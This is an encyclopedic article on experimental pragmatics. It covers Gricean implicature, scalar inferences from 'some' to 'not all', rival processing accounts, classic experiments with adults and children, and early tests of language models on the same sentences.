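# Experimental pragmatics: testing Gricean accounts of inference in people and language models

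## What Grice claimed and what an experiment can test

Experimental pragmatics is the branch of linguistics and psychology that uses controlled experiments to find out how people get from the words they hear to what the speaker meant. Pragmatics, the study of how people use and understand sentences in particular situations, developed among philosophers, and much of the experimental work tests ideas that go back to one of them, H. P. Grice (1913–1988). In a standard example, someone asks, "Did the students pass?" and hears, "Some did." The hearer will usually conclude that some students failed, even though the answer would also be true if they had all passed, because "some" on its own rules out only "none".

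The literal reading of a sentence is what it says by the meanings of its words alone. For "some", that is "at least one, possibly all". The enriched reading adds whatever the hearer infers that the speaker meant, which here gives "some but not all". Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, introduced the word "implicature" for the added part, which the speaker conveys without saying it. In his opening example, A asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and B answers that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. B's last remark literally means only that the friend has so far stayed out of prison. B may have meant that the friend is the sort of man to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous, and A may have to ask which.

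Grice argued against giving words like "some" two meanings, though that explanation seems simpler at first. Logicians had long noticed that "and", "or" and "some" seem to mean more than the corresponding logical symbols. One camp blamed natural language for being untidy, and another replied that it has a logic of its own. Grice thought both camps had accepted a difference that, broadly speaking, does not exist. In his view, the words mean about what the symbols mean, and the rest of what people understand by them comes from the conditions under which people talk to each other. If he was right, a few general principles can explain this extra meaning without a separate double meaning for each word.

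### From "some" to "not all"

Grice held that conversation is normally a joint undertaking with some accepted purpose, and that participants expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at each stage. He called this the cooperative principle and added more specific maxims in four categories. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, though Grice had doubts about the second half. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant", which Grice admitted raised problems he found very hard. Under Manner, speakers should avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief and be orderly. He thought the principle and maxims also had counterparts outside language, as when someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four,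 not two or six.

Implicatures arise because hearers keep assuming that a speaker is cooperating even when a remark seems uncooperative. A philosophy teacher writes a reference for a pupil and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more than that, and must know that the reader wants more. So the reader infers that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but would rather not write it down.

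The linguist Laurence Horn extended Grice's reasoning to "some" in 1972; Grice had not worked through that word in his lecture. It has since become the textbook case of a scalar implicature, in which a listener hears a weaker word and infers that a stronger word the speaker could have used does not apply. In the exam example, the argument runs as follows.

1. The speaker said that some students passed.
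2. "All of them did" would have told the questioner more, and the extra information bears on the question.
3. A cooperative speaker who believed that all had passed would have said so.
4. So the speaker does not believe that all passed.
5. The speaker knows how the whole class did.
6. So the speaker believes that not all passed, and, if she is right, not all did.

*The Cost of the Epistemic Step* (Spychalska, Reimer and colleagues, 2021) sets out the logic behind the fifth line, on which the whole inference depends. Let p stand for "all the students passed" and B(p) for "the speaker believes p". From the maxim of Quantity, the hearer can conclude only not-B(p), which linguists call the primary implicature. It is true both of a speaker who believes that somebody failed and of one who has seen half the results and has no idea about the rest. To conclude more, the hearer needs a competence assumption,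 which is that the speaker has a settled view, either B(p) or B(not-p). Since the primary implicature rules out B(p), the hearer can then conclude B(not-p). This is the secondary implicature, and the move to it from the primary one is called the epistemic step.

Without the competence assumption, the same maxim yields a different inference. In another of Grice's examples, A is planning a holiday in France and asks B where a friend A would like to visit lives. B says, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than A needs, and the natural explanation is that B lacks the evidence to say more, so B implicates that he does not know which town it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry gives a similar example with "some". If Fred asks Gina whether she knows that all athletes smoke, and she answers "Some athletes smoke", she would normally convey that she does not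 know whether all of them do. The entry treats the pair of inferences as a problem for Grice, since one pattern of reasoning seems to license both "not all" and "I don't know". The competence assumption removes much of the difficulty, because hearers will make it about a teacher with the marks in front of her and not about a passer-by. However, the maxim of Quantity does not supply that assumption, so it must come from another source.

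Line 2 faces a harder objection. "All" is only one of the stronger things the speaker might have said. She might have said "several", or "13 per cent", and nobody hears "Some did" as a denial that several did. The same reasoning can even lead to the opposite conclusion. "Some but not all" also says more than "some", and if the speaker's not saying it showed that it was false, the hearer would have to conclude that everybody passed. Horn therefore limited the alternatives, the things a speaker could have said instead, to words that form a scale. On a scale such as ⟨all, some⟩, the stronger word entails the weaker one, and using the weaker one suggests that the stronger does not apply. This blocks the bad inferences, though critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reply that the derivation looks convincing only to someone who already knows how it should come out. They have a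 point, because Grice's maxims do not specify which alternatives a hearer considers, and researchers have to find that out by observing what hearers do.

### Taking it back

A speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradicting herself. "Some did; in fact, they all did" is acceptable, but "Some did; in fact, none did" is a contradiction. Grice called this withdrawal cancellation, and it is the usual evidence that "not all" is not part of the meaning of "some". Context can also cancel an implicature without any added words. Suppose the college will hold a party if at least one student passes, and the caterer calls to ask whether it is going ahead. "Some passed" tells him all he needs to know, so he has little reason to infer that anyone failed.

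Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, describes working out an implicature as inference to the best explanation rather than deduction. The hearer wants to know why the speaker chose these words in these circumstances, and a new fact can make a different explanation better, so one would expect that an implicature can be withdrawn. For the same reason, the hearer's conclusion can be more or less secure, and later researchers use probabilistic models to quantify how secure it is.

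Grice also distinguished particularized implicatures, which depend on the occasion, from generalized ones, which a form of words tends to carry without any special context. Suppose a driver says he is out of petrol, and a stranger tells him there is a garage round the corner. The stranger implicates that the garage is open, or may be, but only because the driver needs petrol, so the implicature is particularized. "X is meeting a woman this evening" normally carries the generalized implicature that the woman is not X's wife, mother or sister. Grice warned that uncontroversial examples of generalized implicature were hard to find, but most linguists include the inference from "some" to "not all".

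The distinction matters to experimenters because "not all" is a definite proposition, while many particularized implicatures have no single right interpretation. The remark about prison is an example, and Grice accepted that the list of possible interpretations may be open. If every student in a picture has passed, "Some students passed" is true on the literal reading and false on the enriched one, so a participant's verdict can show which reading they used.

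### Why an argument is not yet a prediction

These claims do not describe what goes on in a hearer's head. Grice required that a conversational implicature be capable of being worked out, "even if it can in fact be intuitively grasped", and that the intuition be replaceable by an argument. The hearer need not go through that argument. Similarly, a shopkeeper may see at a glance that a customer has handed over the right money, and arithmetic justifies her judgment whether or not she did the sum. Commentators still disagree about how to take the maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pragmatics* (2006) leaves open whether speakers and hearers actually observe them or whether they are a theorist's tools for rational reconstruction, that is, for showing after the fact why an inference was reasonable.

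The philosopher Michael Devitt, as reported in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, draws a related distinction between what a speaker meant and how a hearer works it out. What the speaker meant depends on what the speaker did and intended, and nothing the hearer does can change it. A half-second delay before a button press is therefore evidence about how the hearer works out the meaning, and does not affect Grice's definition of implicature.

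So response speed neither confirms nor refutes Grice's account. An experiment can, however, directly test what the inference depends on. If people accept "not all" on the grounds given in the argument above, removing one of those grounds should weaken the inference. Hearers should draw it less often when the speaker has seen only half the marks, when nobody cares whether all passed, or when the speaker has reason to be evasive. If hearers still inferred "not all" from a speaker they knew to be ignorant of whether all passed, that would be a problem for Grice's account, however quickly they responded.

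Predictions about time also require a theory of processing that specifies which reading the hearer builds first and how much effort it takes to move to the other. They require a linking hypothesis too, which is an assumption about what a given button press or delay reveals. Much of the dispute in the field is about which theory of processing to adopt.

### Four accounts of the inference

Chemla and Singh describe it as uncontroversial that a scalar implicature results from competition between the sentence the speaker uttered and a slightly different one that she did not. The rival theories disagree about how the competition works and when it takes place.

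The linguist Stephen Levinson built the default account on Grice's generalized implicatures. He placed a middle layer of presumptive meanings between the fixed meaning of a sentence and what a speaker means by it on one occasion. These presumptive meanings rest on general expectations about how people use language. The inference from "some" to "not all" rests on the expectation "What isn't said, isn't", restricted to words on a scale. A hearer who applies it does not have to work out this particular speaker's intentions or wait for the end of the sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* entry, Levinson's inferences can arise at a single word or phrase. If the rest of the sentence or the context conflicts with the inference, the hearer cancels it and only then reaches the literal reading, with extra effort. The account is hard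 to test experimentally because a hearer who cancels an implicature ends up with the same interpretation as one who never drew it. According to the same entry, the existing evidence still makes it difficult to decide between these two possibilities.

Relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed in the 1980s, replaces the maxims with a general claim about the mind: people attend to whatever seems likely to improve their knowledge most for the least mental effort. A hearer takes the easiest path to an interpretation and stops at the first one that meets his expectations of relevance. The caterer may well stop at the literal reading of "some", but a parent with a child in the class will want more information and will enrich the word to get it. The effort account applies this theory to scalar implicatures. It holds that hearers build the enriched reading only when the context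 calls for it, and that doing so takes extra processing. Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck later tested this prediction against Levinson's by timing people's judgments of sentences. Critics object that relevance theorists have no unit for effort, which might be time, energy or the number of inferential steps. Experiments that use response times to measure effort assume the first of these.

Katsos and Cummins caution that evidence against the default account is not necessarily evidence for relevance theory, which derives every implicature by the same strategy. Even if "not all" does not arise by default, it may still arise by a different mechanism from a one-off hint about a garage.

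The constraint-based account drops the assumption that one reading must always come first. Hearers use many cues at once, including the wording, the question under discussion and what they know about the speaker. Kursat and Degen, in *Probability and processing speed of scalar inferences is context-dependent*, state the central prediction that both the probability of a reading and the speed at which hearers process it depend on how much the context supports it. Even the words "of the" may matter, so hearers may treat "some of the students" and "some students" differently. Hearers should reach an enriched reading quickly when the cues strongly support it and slowly when the cues go against it. The account can therefore accommodate results that look contradictory under the other accounts, but it rules out very little until somebody has measured the cues independently of the responses they are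 meant to explain.

On the grammatical account, which the linguist Gennaro Chierchia and his colleagues defend, "not all" comes from the structure of the sentence rather than from reasoning about the speaker. That structure may contain a silent operator that works much like "only". "Some students passed" means "Only some students passed" if the operator is present, and has its literal reading if it is absent. The sentence is therefore ambiguous, and a speaker who adds "in fact, they all did" is showing the hearer which structure they meant. Since both views can explain cancellation, the classic evidence for Grice, it doesn't help us choose between them.

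The Gricean and grammatical accounts differ on an example from Spychalska and colleagues, in which six cards lie on a table, four face up and all hearts, the other two face down. A player says, "Some of the cards are hearts." On the Gricean view, this is a sensible thing to say and conveys only that the player does not believe that all six are hearts. The epistemic step fails because she cannot know whether they are. On the grammatical view, a hearer may also take her to have said that only some are hearts, which she lacks the evidence to assert. The grammatical account would gain support if people heard the remark that way, but it would not be refuted if they didn't. Chierchia and his colleagues make the operator obligatory only when the alternatives are "active" in the context, so a defender can answer that the player's ignorance kept "all" inactive. They also do not deny that Gricean reasoning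 takes place.

The grammatical account also specifies which readings a sentence has, but not how long a hearer takes to settle on one. In *Context, Content, and the Occasional Costs of Implicature Computation*, Singh (2019) points out that strengthening a meaning sometimes makes it harder to process and sometimes easier. For instance, the "exactly three" reading of "three" is easier to process than the basic one. He therefore explains processing difficulty by the resulting meanings and how they update the context, not by the mechanism that does the strengthening.

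| Account | How often hearers enrich "some" | Speed | Effect of context | Dependence on the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Nearly always, unless something speaks against it | The enriched reading comes at once; returning to the literal one takes extra time | Context cancels an inference that would otherwise stand | The speaker's ignorance is a reason to cancel |
| Effort | Only where the literal reading is not relevant enough | The enriched reading takes longer | Context prompts the inference | Hearers allow for what the speaker is able and willing to say |
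| Constraint-based | By degrees, according to the strength of the cues | Fast with strong support, slow when support is weak or cues conflict | Context shapes both frequency and speed | The speaker's knowledge is one cue among several |
| Grammatical | As often as hearers adopt the structure with the silent operator | No prediction without a separate theory of costs | Context makes alternatives active | The enriched reading can survive the speaker's ignorance |

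The first three accounts in the table are mainly about how a hearer arrives at a reading, while the grammatical account is about where the reading comes from, so someone could hold it together with a constraint-based view of timing. No single measurement will decide among all the accounts. Response times mostly help decide between the default and effort accounts, and manipulating what the speaker knows mostly helps decide between the Gricean and grammatical accounts.

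### Some terms for language models

Researchers now give the same sentences to language models and people. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next in a passage. It gives each candidate a next-word probability between 0 and 1. (Strictly, the candidates are tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words.) For example, "failed" should get a much higher probability than "sang" after "Some of the students passed and the others". To write an answer, the program uses these probabilities to choose a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An experimenter can either compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" or let the model write a reply.

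Reasoning models produce text, known as thinking, before they answer, and users can often limit its length. This text may include a derivation of "not all" as clear as the six lines above. But the answer may not have depended on that derivation, just as a human hearer who can give a Gricean argument when asked may not have used it to understand the speaker.

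## How pragmatics became an experimental field

Psychologists were running experiments on implied meaning by the mid-1970s, more than twenty years before the field had a name. Some were psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, and they wanted to know how a hearer recognises a request phrased as a question. Others studied reasoning and were trying to explain why intelligent adults failed simple logic problems, which some suspected was due to the wording. The two groups had little contact until around 2000, and their experiments had rather different implications for Grice's account.

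### Requests phrased as questions

"Could you stop fidgeting?" has the grammar of a question about ability, but a hearer who says "Yes, I could" and goes on fidgeting has missed the request. Philosophers call this an indirect speech act, because the speaker makes a request by asking something else. In the 1970s they disagreed about how it worked. On one account, "could you" is an idiom for requesting, and the hearer understands the request directly. On the other, the hearer first takes the sentence as a question, sees that nobody would want the answer, and works out the request from there. The hearer reaches the same meaning on both accounts, so a theorist's intuitions about meaning cannot decide between them. Response times might, since an idiom should take no longer to understand than a direct request.

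*Understanding what is meant from what is said* (Clark and Lucy, 1975) found that indirect requests did take longer, and concluded that hearers construct the literal meaning before they reach the conveyed one. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs disagreed, and some of his best evidence came from idioms. *Spilling the beans on understanding and memory for idioms in conversation* (Gibbs, 1980) reported that people following a conversation understood an idiom faster in its usual sense than when the speaker meant it literally. If the literal meaning had to come first, the literal use should have been quicker. However, people may store a familiar idiom in memory much as they store a single word. The result therefore shows that hearers can skip the literal meaning of a familiar idiom, but leaves open what they do with a remark they haven't heard before.

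Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, studied what people say in reply rather than how long they take. "Can you tell me the time?" is literally a question about ability, but it also conveys a request. "Yes, it's six" answers both, while "It's six" answers only the request. Clark proposed that people include the "yes" when they think the speaker seriously wants to know whether they can help, and drop it when they take the question as a courtesy. For example, someone might ask a colleague, "Can you tell me the square root of ten?" If the colleague has a table of square roots open in front of him, the speaker has no doubt that he can, and the question is a courtesy. If he is in an armchair with the newspaper, the speaker really wants to know whether he can.

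To test this, a woman telephoned 150 small businesses in the San Francisco area to find out when they closed, using each of five wordings with thirty of them, and wrote down their exact replies. Clark treated a reply as the outcome of two decisions. With probability q, the merchant thinks the literal question is serious and answers it. If he answers it, he goes on to give the closing time with probability r, the probability that he thinks the caller wants that too. If he doesn't answer the literal question, he gives the time anyway, since he has to say something. A bare "yes" or "no" should then occur with probability q(1 − r), an answer followed by the time with probability qr, and the time alone with probability 1 − q. The share of merchants who answered the literal question therefore estimates q, and the share of those who also gave the time estimates r.

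| Wording | Answered the literal question (q) | Of those, also gave the time (r) |
|---|---|---|
| What time do you close tonight? | 0% | – |
| Could you tell me what time you close tonight? | 0% | – |
| Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight? | 24% | 100% |
| Do you close before seven tonight? | 72% | 81% |
| I was wondering whether you close before seven tonight? | 63% | 95% |

No merchant said "yes" to the direct question in the first row, so the word was not just filler while the merchant thought. With the last two wordings, most merchants took the literal question seriously and still understood what the caller wanted. They also had more trouble with these wordings. They asked for clarification or showed similar hesitation in 14 and 17 per cent of the calls, compared with none for the other three wordings.

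The experiment could not show why "Could you tell me" worked so differently from "Do you close before seven". The first is a conventional way to ask, mentions exactly what the caller wants, and has an obvious answer when taken literally, and Clark acknowledged that these differences occurred together. A merchant might also add a "yes" to be polite, which would raise the estimate of q. The replies show what merchants thought the caller meant, but not the order in which they worked it out. Sperber and Noveck (2004), in their *Introduction* to *Experimental Pragmatics*, describe most of Clark's merchants as answering "Can you tell me what time you close?" with something like "Yes, we close at six", but in this first experiment none of the thirty merchants who heard "Could you tell me" did so.

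### Wrong answers in logic tasks

Experimenters who study reasoning use words both to explain the task and to state the problem. A participant who understands either differently from the experimenter is solving a different problem, and the experimenter may mark a correct answer to that problem as wrong. The psychologist Mary Henle argued in 1962 that some apparent irrationality arose this way.

Logical words are an obvious source of trouble because people often take them to mean more than they do in logic. In logic, "Some of the artists are beekeepers" follows from "All of the artists are beekeepers", provided there are any artists. A participant who takes "some" to mean "some but not all" will reject the inference. "A or B" is true in logic when both halves are true, but a diner who may have soup or salad does not expect both. A child who hears "If you finish your soup, you'll get ice cream"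 will probably conclude that without finishing the soup there is no ice cream, which is a fallacy in logic. Martin Braine and Barbara Rumain studied how children understand "or" in 1981, and later work found that children were more willing than adults to accept "A or B" when both were true, which is the correct answer in logic. Ira Noveck found the same pattern with other logical words in 2001, and his study became one of the starting points of the new field.

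Guy Politzer, for years one of the few reasoning researchers to insist on pragmatics, applied the idea to a famous problem of Jean Piaget's. An experimenter shows a child five daisies and three tulips and asks, "Are there more daisies or more flowers?" Five-year-olds tend to say daisies, and Piaget's followers took this as a failure to grasp that a class includes its subclasses. Politzer argued that the children understood "flowers" as the flowers that were not daisies, a natural reading when the question contrasts the two. In support of this, Sperber and Noveck report that a short series of clarifying questions led even the youngest children to show that they understood class inclusion. The same kind of misunderstanding can also make people seem to reason better than they do, when an unforeseen reading happens to produce the answer the experimenter wanted.

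But people sometimes take "or" to exclude "both" because of what they know about the world, not because they are making an inference about the speaker. Noveck and Sperber (2007), in *The why and how of experimental pragmatics*, point out that "Jane is in Paris or in Madrid" rules out both only because nobody can be in two cities at once. To test the word itself, an experimenter needs a sentence such as "Our employees speak French or Spanish", where both could be true. The exclusive reading seems much less automatic there.

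A chapter on this early work in Noveck (2018), *Experimental pragmatics*, contrasts the two traditions. Grice's work helped explain why people gave non-logical answers to logic problems, while experiments on metaphor and similar topics went against what Noveck calls "extrapolations" of Gricean theory. The word is right because it was others, building on Grice's work, who proposed the psychological model in which hearers must try the literal meaning first.

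### What each side lacked

Noveck and the relevance theorist Dan Sperber brought the two groups together at a workshop in Lyon in 2001 and edited the 2004 volume that followed. In their introduction, they argue that each discipline had what the other needed. Pragmatics had several detailed theories, but all of them could explain the standard examples, and their proponents rarely used any evidence beyond their own intuitions about invented remarks. So they argued about which theory was simpler or more explanatory, without reaching agreement. Psycholinguists had good methods and a long experimental tradition, but hardly ever used them to test a systematic pragmatic theory. They tended to study whatever suited their methods, so as of 2004 they had done a great deal of work on metaphor and very little on implicature.

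Noveck and Sperber accept that intuitions have served the study of grammar and literal meaning well, but they think pragmatic intuitions are different. "John knows that it is raining" entails "It is raining" partly because speakers judge that it does, so their intuition is itself a fact about the sentence's meaning. A pragmatic intuition in a journal article is usually a prediction about how somebody would understand a remark from a particular person in a particular situation. Such predictions are often good, but they can be wrong. Introspection is even less reliable for telling which of two readings came first.

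Asking ordinary people for their intuitions does not solve the problem either. Gibbs and Jessica Moise reported in 1997 that people recognise a distinction between what a speaker says and what she implicates. *Experimental pragmatics and what is said*, a reply to them, reports that attempts to repeat and adapt their experiments did not confirm this. When asked which paraphrase best reflected what the speaker had said, participants chose the implicature under some conditions. People use "what she said" loosely in everyday life, so a task that depends on the philosopher's sense of the phrase may measure little more than how participants understand the instructions.

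### Why "some" became the test case

An experimenter can test how people interpret "some" by asking whether a sentence is true, because the answer can differ between the literal and enriched readings. Participants don't need to know anything about implicature. The experimenter can make dozens of items by changing the nouns, and use matching sentences containing "all" as controls.

Katsos and Cummins add that the rival theories agree about how people interpret the straightforward cases but disagree about details of processing that are too fine for introspection. The theories are also explicit enough to predict how adults process the word and how children learn it, and testing those predictions bears on the larger question of where literal meaning ends and inference begins.

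The last four chapters of the 2004 volume deal with scalar implicature. In one, Anne Bezuidenhout and Robin Morris tracked people's eyes as they read passages such as "Some books had color pictures. In fact all of them did". A reader who has already inferred "not all" should slow down or look back on reaching the second sentence. To test the default account and relevance theory this way, Bezuidenhout and Morris first had to turn each into a model of reading. They thought most of the evidence favoured the model inspired by relevance theory, but added that the default model could be modified to fit.

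In a review of the volume *Experimental Pragmatics*, the linguist Rick Nouwen (2005) complained that researchers in several chapters tested their own processing model, which was only loosely based on a published theory, so refuting the model need not refute the theory. He still recommended the book and expected that results like these would force theorists to be more specific. That has partly happened, but researchers can still adjust a model after seeing the results, which is a problem for anyone who wants to settle the argument with response times.

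### From a workshop to a discipline

The name was in use before the volume appeared. A first workshop on experimental pragmatics took place in Luton, England, in 1998. A regular conference, now known as XPrag, began in Cambridge in 2005 and has met every two years since, with its first US meeting in 2015. From 2009 to 2014 the European Science Foundation funded a research network, Euro-XPrag, which supported workshops and collaborations between laboratories, and the German Research Foundation started a national programme in 2014. When Noveck's book came out in 2018, the field was established enough for him to write its history. The book has two chapters on scalar implicature and others on conditionals and on reference (how speakers pick out things and people).

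In 2004 Sperber and Noveck warned that topics with a ready experimental method get studied in great detail while others of equal importance are neglected. They were thinking of metaphor, but the success of experiments on "some" meant that within a few years the warning applied to scalar implicature, which came to dominate the journals. Gibbs and Herbert Colston later called for "an expanded vision of experimental pragmatics" in *Experimental Approaches to Pragmatics*, a collection edited by Cuccio, Perconti and colleagues (2022).

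The usual and correct reply is that researchers in the field have always studied other topics too. Metaphor is the oldest example. On the traditional view, as Giora (1997) describes it in *Graded salience hypothesis*, hearers look for a metaphor only after some sign that the literal reading has failed. They should therefore take longer to understand "My job is a jail" than "Tel-Mond is a jail", where Tel-Mond really is one. Sam Glucksberg's experiments suggested instead that people understand such metaphors as automatically as literal language. Giora took an intermediate position, that the most familiar meaning comes to mind fastest, whether or not it is literal, and that context has a separate effect. Researchers have also studied irony since the 1980s. Julia Jorgensen, George Miller and Sperber tested a theory of it in 1984, and in 2012 Nicola Spotorno, Noveck and colleagues used brain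 imaging to argue that understanding irony involves thinking about the speaker's state of mind.

Work on reference has changed the theory most. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, start from a view common around 1970, that a speaker looks over the objects in front of her and gives just enough description to single one out. If there are other circles and other small figures, she has to say "the small circle". As with "some", the right words depend on the alternatives. Experiments and recordings of conversation then showed how much the hearer contributes, for example when speaker and hearer settle on a temporary name for something and keep using it.

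The 2004 introduction also describes an experiment on reference by Tomoko Matsui. A speaker says she prefers the restaurant on the corner to the student canteen and adds, "The cappuccino is less expensive." Four in five participants said that canteens generally have the cheaper coffee, and the canteen is also the place mentioned last. Yet every participant answered that the speaker meant the restaurant's cappuccino. Sperber and Noveck credit relevance theory with explaining this, because only that reading gives a reason for the speaker's preference. The result counts against theories that rely on general knowledge or on the nearest noun. It is weaker evidence for relevance theory in particular, since any account on which hearers expect the second sentence to explain the first would predict the same answer.

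It is unfair to call the field as a whole narrow, but the criticism partly applies to conclusions about implicature in general that rest on "some" alone. Noveck observes that people's enrichments of conditionals do not match their enrichments of scalar words, and even among scalar words the rates of enrichment vary widely.

When researchers began applying the field's tasks to language models, they also started with "some". Two of the first studies appeared in 2020. Paloma Jeretič, Alex Warstadt and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences, one with "some" and one with "not all", and tested whether the models treated the second as following from the first. Sebastian Schuster, Yuxing Chen and Judith Degen trained a neural network to predict how strongly people would infer "not all" from a given sentence.

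## Judging sentences that are true but say too little

In the field's standard experiment on "some", a participant reads or hears a sentence and says whether it is true. The critical sentences are underinformative, meaning literally true but weaker than the facts allow, such as "Some elephants are mammals" when all elephants are. Experimenters count "true" as a sign of the literal reading and "false" as a sign of the enriched one. The share of "false" answers is the pragmatic response rate, which many papers call the implicature rate.

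Researchers call this a truth-value judgement task, which they borrowed from work on children's grammar. *Scalar implicatures* (Papafragou and Musolino, 2003) describes the usual version, in which one experimenter acts out a short story with toys while another speaks for a puppet. At the end the puppet says what happened, and the child decides whether the puppet was right. Adults usually just read sentences and press one of two keys.

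### One set of sentences

In an experiment published in 2004, Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck gave adults six types of sentence. Noveck and Sperber illustrate each type with a sentence about elephants.

| Sentence | Literal reading | Enriched reading | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some elephants are mammals | True | False | The underinformative target |
| Some mammals are elephants | True | True | Shows whether participants accept an ordinary use of "some" |
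| Some elephants are insects | False | False | Shows whether they reject "some" when "none" is the truth |
| All elephants are mammals | True | True | Shows whether they know the fact that makes the target too weak |
| All mammals are elephants | False | False | Shows whether they attend to "all" |
| All elephants are insects | False | False | Balances the true "all" sentences |

A computer paired animals with categories at random, and each participant judged nine sentences of each type. Participants answered "false" to the underinformative sentences about 60 per cent of the time.

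A "false" response to "Some elephants are mammals" would be hard to interpret without the other five sentence types. The participant might not know that elephants are mammals, or might dislike any sentence that starts with "some". If she accepts sentences like "All elephants are mammals" and "Some mammals are elephants", neither explanation holds, and she seems to be objecting to "some" where "all" would be true. The controls also help to catch a participant who skips the first word. She would accept "Some elephants are mammals" because she read it as "Elephants are mammals", but she would probably reject "Some mammals are elephants" because she read it as "Mammals are elephants".

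The target sentence also avoids the problem with "Jane is in Paris or in Madrid", because nobody can infer "not all" from what they know about elephants.

The drawback is that people rarely have a reason to say "Some elephants are mammals". Grice's argument assumes a speaker with a purpose, and this sentence has no such speaker. Participants have to guess what the experimenter wants to know, and several of the results below depend on their guesses.

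### Children who agree more often than adults

Noveck's own experiments with children, in *When children are more logical than adults* (2001), began with "might", which is weaker than "must" in the way that "some" is weaker than "all". Each child saw two open boxes, one holding a parrot and the other a parrot and a bear. A puppet explained that a third, covered box had the same contents as one of the open ones. The covered box therefore had to contain a parrot, but the puppet said only, "There might be a parrot in the box."

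Adults agreed with the puppet 35 per cent of the time, compared with 72, 80 and 69 per cent for five-, seven- and nine-year-olds. We can learn little from the five-year-olds' answers, because these children did no better than chance on questions about the bear. The seven-year-olds did well enough on the control questions (77 per cent) to show that they understood the game, but they accepted "might" more than twice as often as adults did.

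Noveck then tested the French word for "some", *certains*, with sentences such as "Some giraffes have long necks". Carol Smith had used similar sentences in 1980 while studying something else, and was surprised that children accepted them. About 87 per cent of Noveck's eight- and ten-year-olds accepted the sentences, compared with 41 per cent of adults. The student who ran the sessions did not know the study's purpose and thought the interesting items were oddities like "Some crows have radios", so is unlikely to have steered the answers. The adult figure is less secure than the children's because, according to Katsos's (2017) teaching slides on the experiment, there were only 15 adults, compared with 31 eight-year-olds and 30 ten-year-olds.

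*Early ERP Evidence for Children's and Adult's Sensitivity to Scalar Implicatures* lists later studies that found the same pattern, with children accepting underinformative sentences with "or", "start" and "some" more often than adults did. This is hard for the default account to explain, because a ten-year-old should be able to draw an inference that arises automatically. But Noveck and Sperber concede that the pattern is not decisive, because people might acquire the default as they grow up. Noveck did not conclude that children cannot draw the inference, only that they are less likely to.

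A second version of the box game gives reason to interpret the adults' answers cautiously too. Before it began, participants practised on boxes containing a horse and a fish and answered pointed questions, such as whether there could be a fish by itself in the covered box. Agreement with "There might be a parrot" then rose to 81 per cent among five-year-olds, 94 per cent among seven-year-olds and 75 per cent among adults. The practice presumably led participants to think the game was about logic, and most adults then answered as logic requires. They are unlikely to have lost the ability to infer "not certain" from "might".

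### Training, context and the missing "all"

If adults answer according to what they think the task is, children may do so too, but guess differently. Papafragou and Musolino tested this with Greek-speaking five-year-olds. In their first experiment, three toy horses jumped over a fence and a puppet called Minnie said, "Some of the horses jumped over the fence." The experimenters asked whether Minnie had "answered well", hoping the participants would consider more than whether the sentence was true. Ten children and ten adults judged sentences with "some", and separate groups of the same size judged "two" (when three horses had jumped) and "start" (when a girl had finished her puzzle).

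Adults rejected the sentences with "some" 92.5 per cent of the time and children 12.5 per cent. The children were not just agreeing with everything, because they usually said "no" to control sentences that called for it. The experimenters chose each control sentence based on the child's previous answer, so a child who had just said "yes" heard one that called for "no".

The second experiment used new children and changed two things. Minnie now sometimes said "silly things", and the children practised helping her to say them better. She would call a toy dog "a little animal with four legs", and if the child didn't correct her, the experimenter supplied "dog". The stories also became contests. In one, another character challenged Mickey to throw three hoops around a pole, Mickey got all three on, and the experimenter asked Minnie how he had done. Her reply, "Mickey put some of the hoops around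 the pole", was a poor answer. Rejections rose to 52.5 per cent for "some", from 10 to 47.5 per cent for "start", and from 65 to 90 per cent for "two". When children objected, they nearly always mentioned the stronger word, as adults had.

The ten children who heard "some" rejected it 52.5 per cent of the time on average, but only one of them was undecided. Five rejected it on at least three of the four trials, and four never did. The new set-up had apparently changed how some children understood the task but had not affected others.

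Papafragou and Musolino could not say whether the training or the contests had made the difference. Guasti, Chierchia and colleagues (2005), in *Why children and adults sometimes (but not always) compute implicatures*, tested the two separately with seven-year-olds. Untrained children accepted sentences like the one about giraffes 88 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for adults. Training in giving the most specific description brought the children down to 52 per cent, but the effect was gone when they were retested a week later. Putting the sentences in context worked even without training. In one story, several characters argued over whether to fetch a treasure by motorbike or on horseback, and all of them chose to ride a horse. When children were told that "some" had done so, they responded much as adults did.

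These results rule out a general inability in children of five to seven, but they don't explain why children need the help. Barner, Brooks and Bale (2011), in *Accessing the unsaid*, proposed that young children reason well enough about what a speaker left out, but don't think of "all" as something the speaker could have said. They showed four-year-olds a picture of three animals, all of them reading, and asked about sentences with "only". "Only some of the animals are reading" is false, and seeing this requires no reasoning about the speaker's intentions, because "only" itself excludes the alternatives. The children accepted this sentence, but they correctly rejected "Only the cat and the dog are reading", where the excluded alternative was an animal they could see. So they understood "only", and they seem to have had trouble connecting "some" with "all".

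This experiment locates the difficulty in the choice of alternatives, a step that Grice's maxims leave open. The result fits what happens when children hear both options. In work by Chierchia and others that Papafragou and Musolino describe, children heard one puppet say "or" and another say "and", and they overwhelmingly rewarded the one who said "and" when both things had happened. Ozturk and Papafragou (2015) found that four- and five-year-olds likewise preferred the stronger of two statements about what may or must be the case when the evidence supported it.

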